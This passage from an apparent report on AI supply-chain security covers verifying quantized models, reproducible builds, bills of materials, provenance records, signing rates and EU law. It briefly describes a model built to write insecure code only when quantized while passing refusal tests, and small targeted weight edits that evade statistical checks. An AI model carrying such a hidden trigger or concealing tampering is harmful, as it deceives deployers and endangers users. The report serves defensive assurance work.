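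Suppliers' own claims are rarely enough to show that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. Singh audited 16 claims of equivalence. None had a threshold, set in advance, for how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and none came with the individual results for the tasks behind it. Singh also examined 1,707 published comparisons. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

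Even 500 prompts test only the behaviour they cover. A model built to write insecure code when quantized could still pass by refusing every harmful request. The company should also compare the two versions on its own everyday tasks and check the outputs for security flaws.

### Rebuilding someone else's file

A developer who has a trusted original model can quantize it and compare the result with the published build. An exact match shows that the publisher changed nothing during quantization, which a signature can't show.

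Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. They matched one file using only the information on the model pages. When they added the list of layer formats and a compiler setting, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Apple one. They then tried to recreate one model's importance matrix from the same sample text. None of the new matrix's 186 entries matched the original exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to share the matrix itself and its hash.

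Accepting a near match would be risky. Untampered builds of a model with 1.5 billion weights differed so much between compilers that about two million small, random changes could pass as normal variation. Liu and Tsai then made a few targeted changes too small for their statistical tests to flag, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

Checking only a random sample of the file isn't enough either. If an attacker has changed m of a file's N blocks and the developer checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one changed block is about 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them were changed, the developer would need to check about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

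Liu and Tsai recommend that llama.cpp adopt the compiler setting that made most builds identical on the two processors they tested. A proposal to do this was still open in September 2026. But an exact match doesn't establish that a model is safe or works, as the failures Patodiya reconstructed showed.

### Packaging: lists of parts and records of builds

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The printer company's list would include the inference engine, every package, the main model, its adapter and the helper models, with the version, supplier and hash of each. When someone reports a flaw in a networking package, the company can search the list to see whether the assistant contains the affected version.

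The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that both have begun to add information specific to AI. An accurate list can still include a dangerous component without any warning, as it would have with LiteLLM 1.107.0 on 21 October. Once the hijack became public, the same list would have helped a company find every product that contained the malware.

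Provenance adds a record of how a file was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known framework for such records. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists their main contents as the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies. Higher SLSA levels require better protection of the build system against tampering.

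A user can compare this record with the publisher's usual practice. If LiteLLM's October release had come with an accurate record, it could have shown that the code came from an unexpected repository. But the user's installer would have needed to know which repository to expect and to reject any other.

Records for quantized models also need to identify any importance matrix used for quantization. Liu and Tsai found that none of the signing and provenance specifications they examined required this. SLSA has general fields that could hold the information, so it would only need an agreed profile for quantized models.

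Neither kind of record shows which website a file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a publisher who uploads one signed package to two registries. The signatures are identical, so a user can't use them to tell which registry supplied the copy.

### Updates

An update can invalidate any of the earlier checks. A new engine version, for example, can change how the application applies the template. The company should therefore repeat the tests for whatever has changed and keep the previous version in case a test fails.

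Each new version also needs to be compared with the original approved version. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 2 points, five updates lower it by 10 points, yet every update would pass a test that allows a 5-point drop from the previous version.

If a security fix is too urgent to wait the usual day, the company can first install the exact patched version on an isolated machine.

### How many publishers sign and document models

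Evidence on signing is limited and partly old. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that publishers signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes to Hugging Face repositories in 2023, or roughly 0.1%. Hugging Face could verify 23.9% of those signatures. On Maven Central, a registry for Java packages that requires signing, the signed share was 97.1%. This suggests that requiring signatures greatly increases signing, although only 72.9% of the Maven signatures were valid.

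Some large organisations have since adopted model signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle hub on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. But a signature helps only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing this check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

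The best figures on bills of materials show what publishers could produce. Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate a bill for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, but they did not count how many publishers supplied their own. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. The tool found a licence for 73% of the models and training datasets for 39%, but a meaningful description for only 211 models.

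Build records for GGUF files are also rare. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories. None recorded the full build environment, though 19 named the llama.cpp version. The files have no standard field for this information, so publishers would have to record it elsewhere.

### What guidance and law require

OWASP's list of risks is advice with no legal force. Its 2025 entry on supply chains recommends signatures, file hashes, an up-to-date bill of materials, scans for known flaws and thorough testing of third-party models. The entry warns that attackers can exploit conversion services, but none of its ten recommendations is to test a model again after compression. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition on 2 September, in which supply chain ranks fourth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

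In July 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-218A, voluntary guidance on secure development for generative AI. It recommends checking the origin and integrity of third-party models and adapters and testing them before use. A developer could reasonably apply this advice to compressed builds.

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI systems, to be used with the general minimum for software. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis describes the guidance as voluntary (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

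The general contents of a software bill of materials also changed on 29 July, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), it replaces a US list from 2021 and covers AI software. Such guidance sets out what suppliers should record, so it is no substitute for a safety test.

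The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Under the Act's timetable, its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. A company that had shipped the hijacked LiteLLM version inside a product in October would probably have had to report it.

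Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take care when choosing third-party components and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies. That minimum can omit much of a dependency chain, since the chains Ma and colleagues measured were most often seven packages long. The printer company's internal assistant would normally fall outside the Act, but a version built into the printers it sells would be covered.

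Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on them since 2 August 2025, with an exception for many open-source models. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, will also need written agreements with many of their suppliers. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

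Neither EU law specifically mentions quantization or requires testing after it, but the AI Act requires makers to test high-risk systems before selling them. If such a system contains a compressed model, testing only the full-precision version arguably would not meet that requirement, because customers receive the compressed one.

### Who should do the checking

Patodiya argues that model registries should test builds with few bits per weight before publishing them. Her 15-task programming test takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card, and none of the 66 passing files she checked further had failed completely. One test by the registry can protect everyone who downloads the file. Without such a test, Ollama's library was still serving five of the failed files unchanged in October 2026, two months after her census.

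That short test would take a manageable amount of computing time. Running it on all 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April would take about 15,000 hours on one card, plus download time, and Patodiya proposes testing only the low-bit files. Comparing each file's safety with the original model's on hundreds of prompts would take far longer. A hub's operators also don't know which template, settings or adapters each application will use.

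Liu and Tsai give more responsibility to repackagers, the people who make the quantized files. They want repackagers to sign a manifest that identifies the original weights, the layer formats, the importance matrix and the build settings. Independent parties could then rebuild the file and record the result in a public log. Repackagers can best supply these details because they chose them, but many are unpaid volunteers, and a faithful copy can still be unsafe.

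In its reply about chat templates, LM Studio said users are responsible for choosing models they trust. A company that deploys a model knows how its staff will use it, and Patodiya advises such companies to test files with their own engine and template. However, a small company may not have the time or expertise, and thousands of companies would repeat the same basic tests.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each party can check something the others can't easily check. A hub can catch files that don't work at all and display each file's template. A repackager can document how it made the file. Only the deploying company can test the finished application, and the EU rules put most legal responsibility on companies that sell products. A volunteer who shares free software outside any business generally has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a manufacturer that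 uses the volunteer's file has to do the checking itself.
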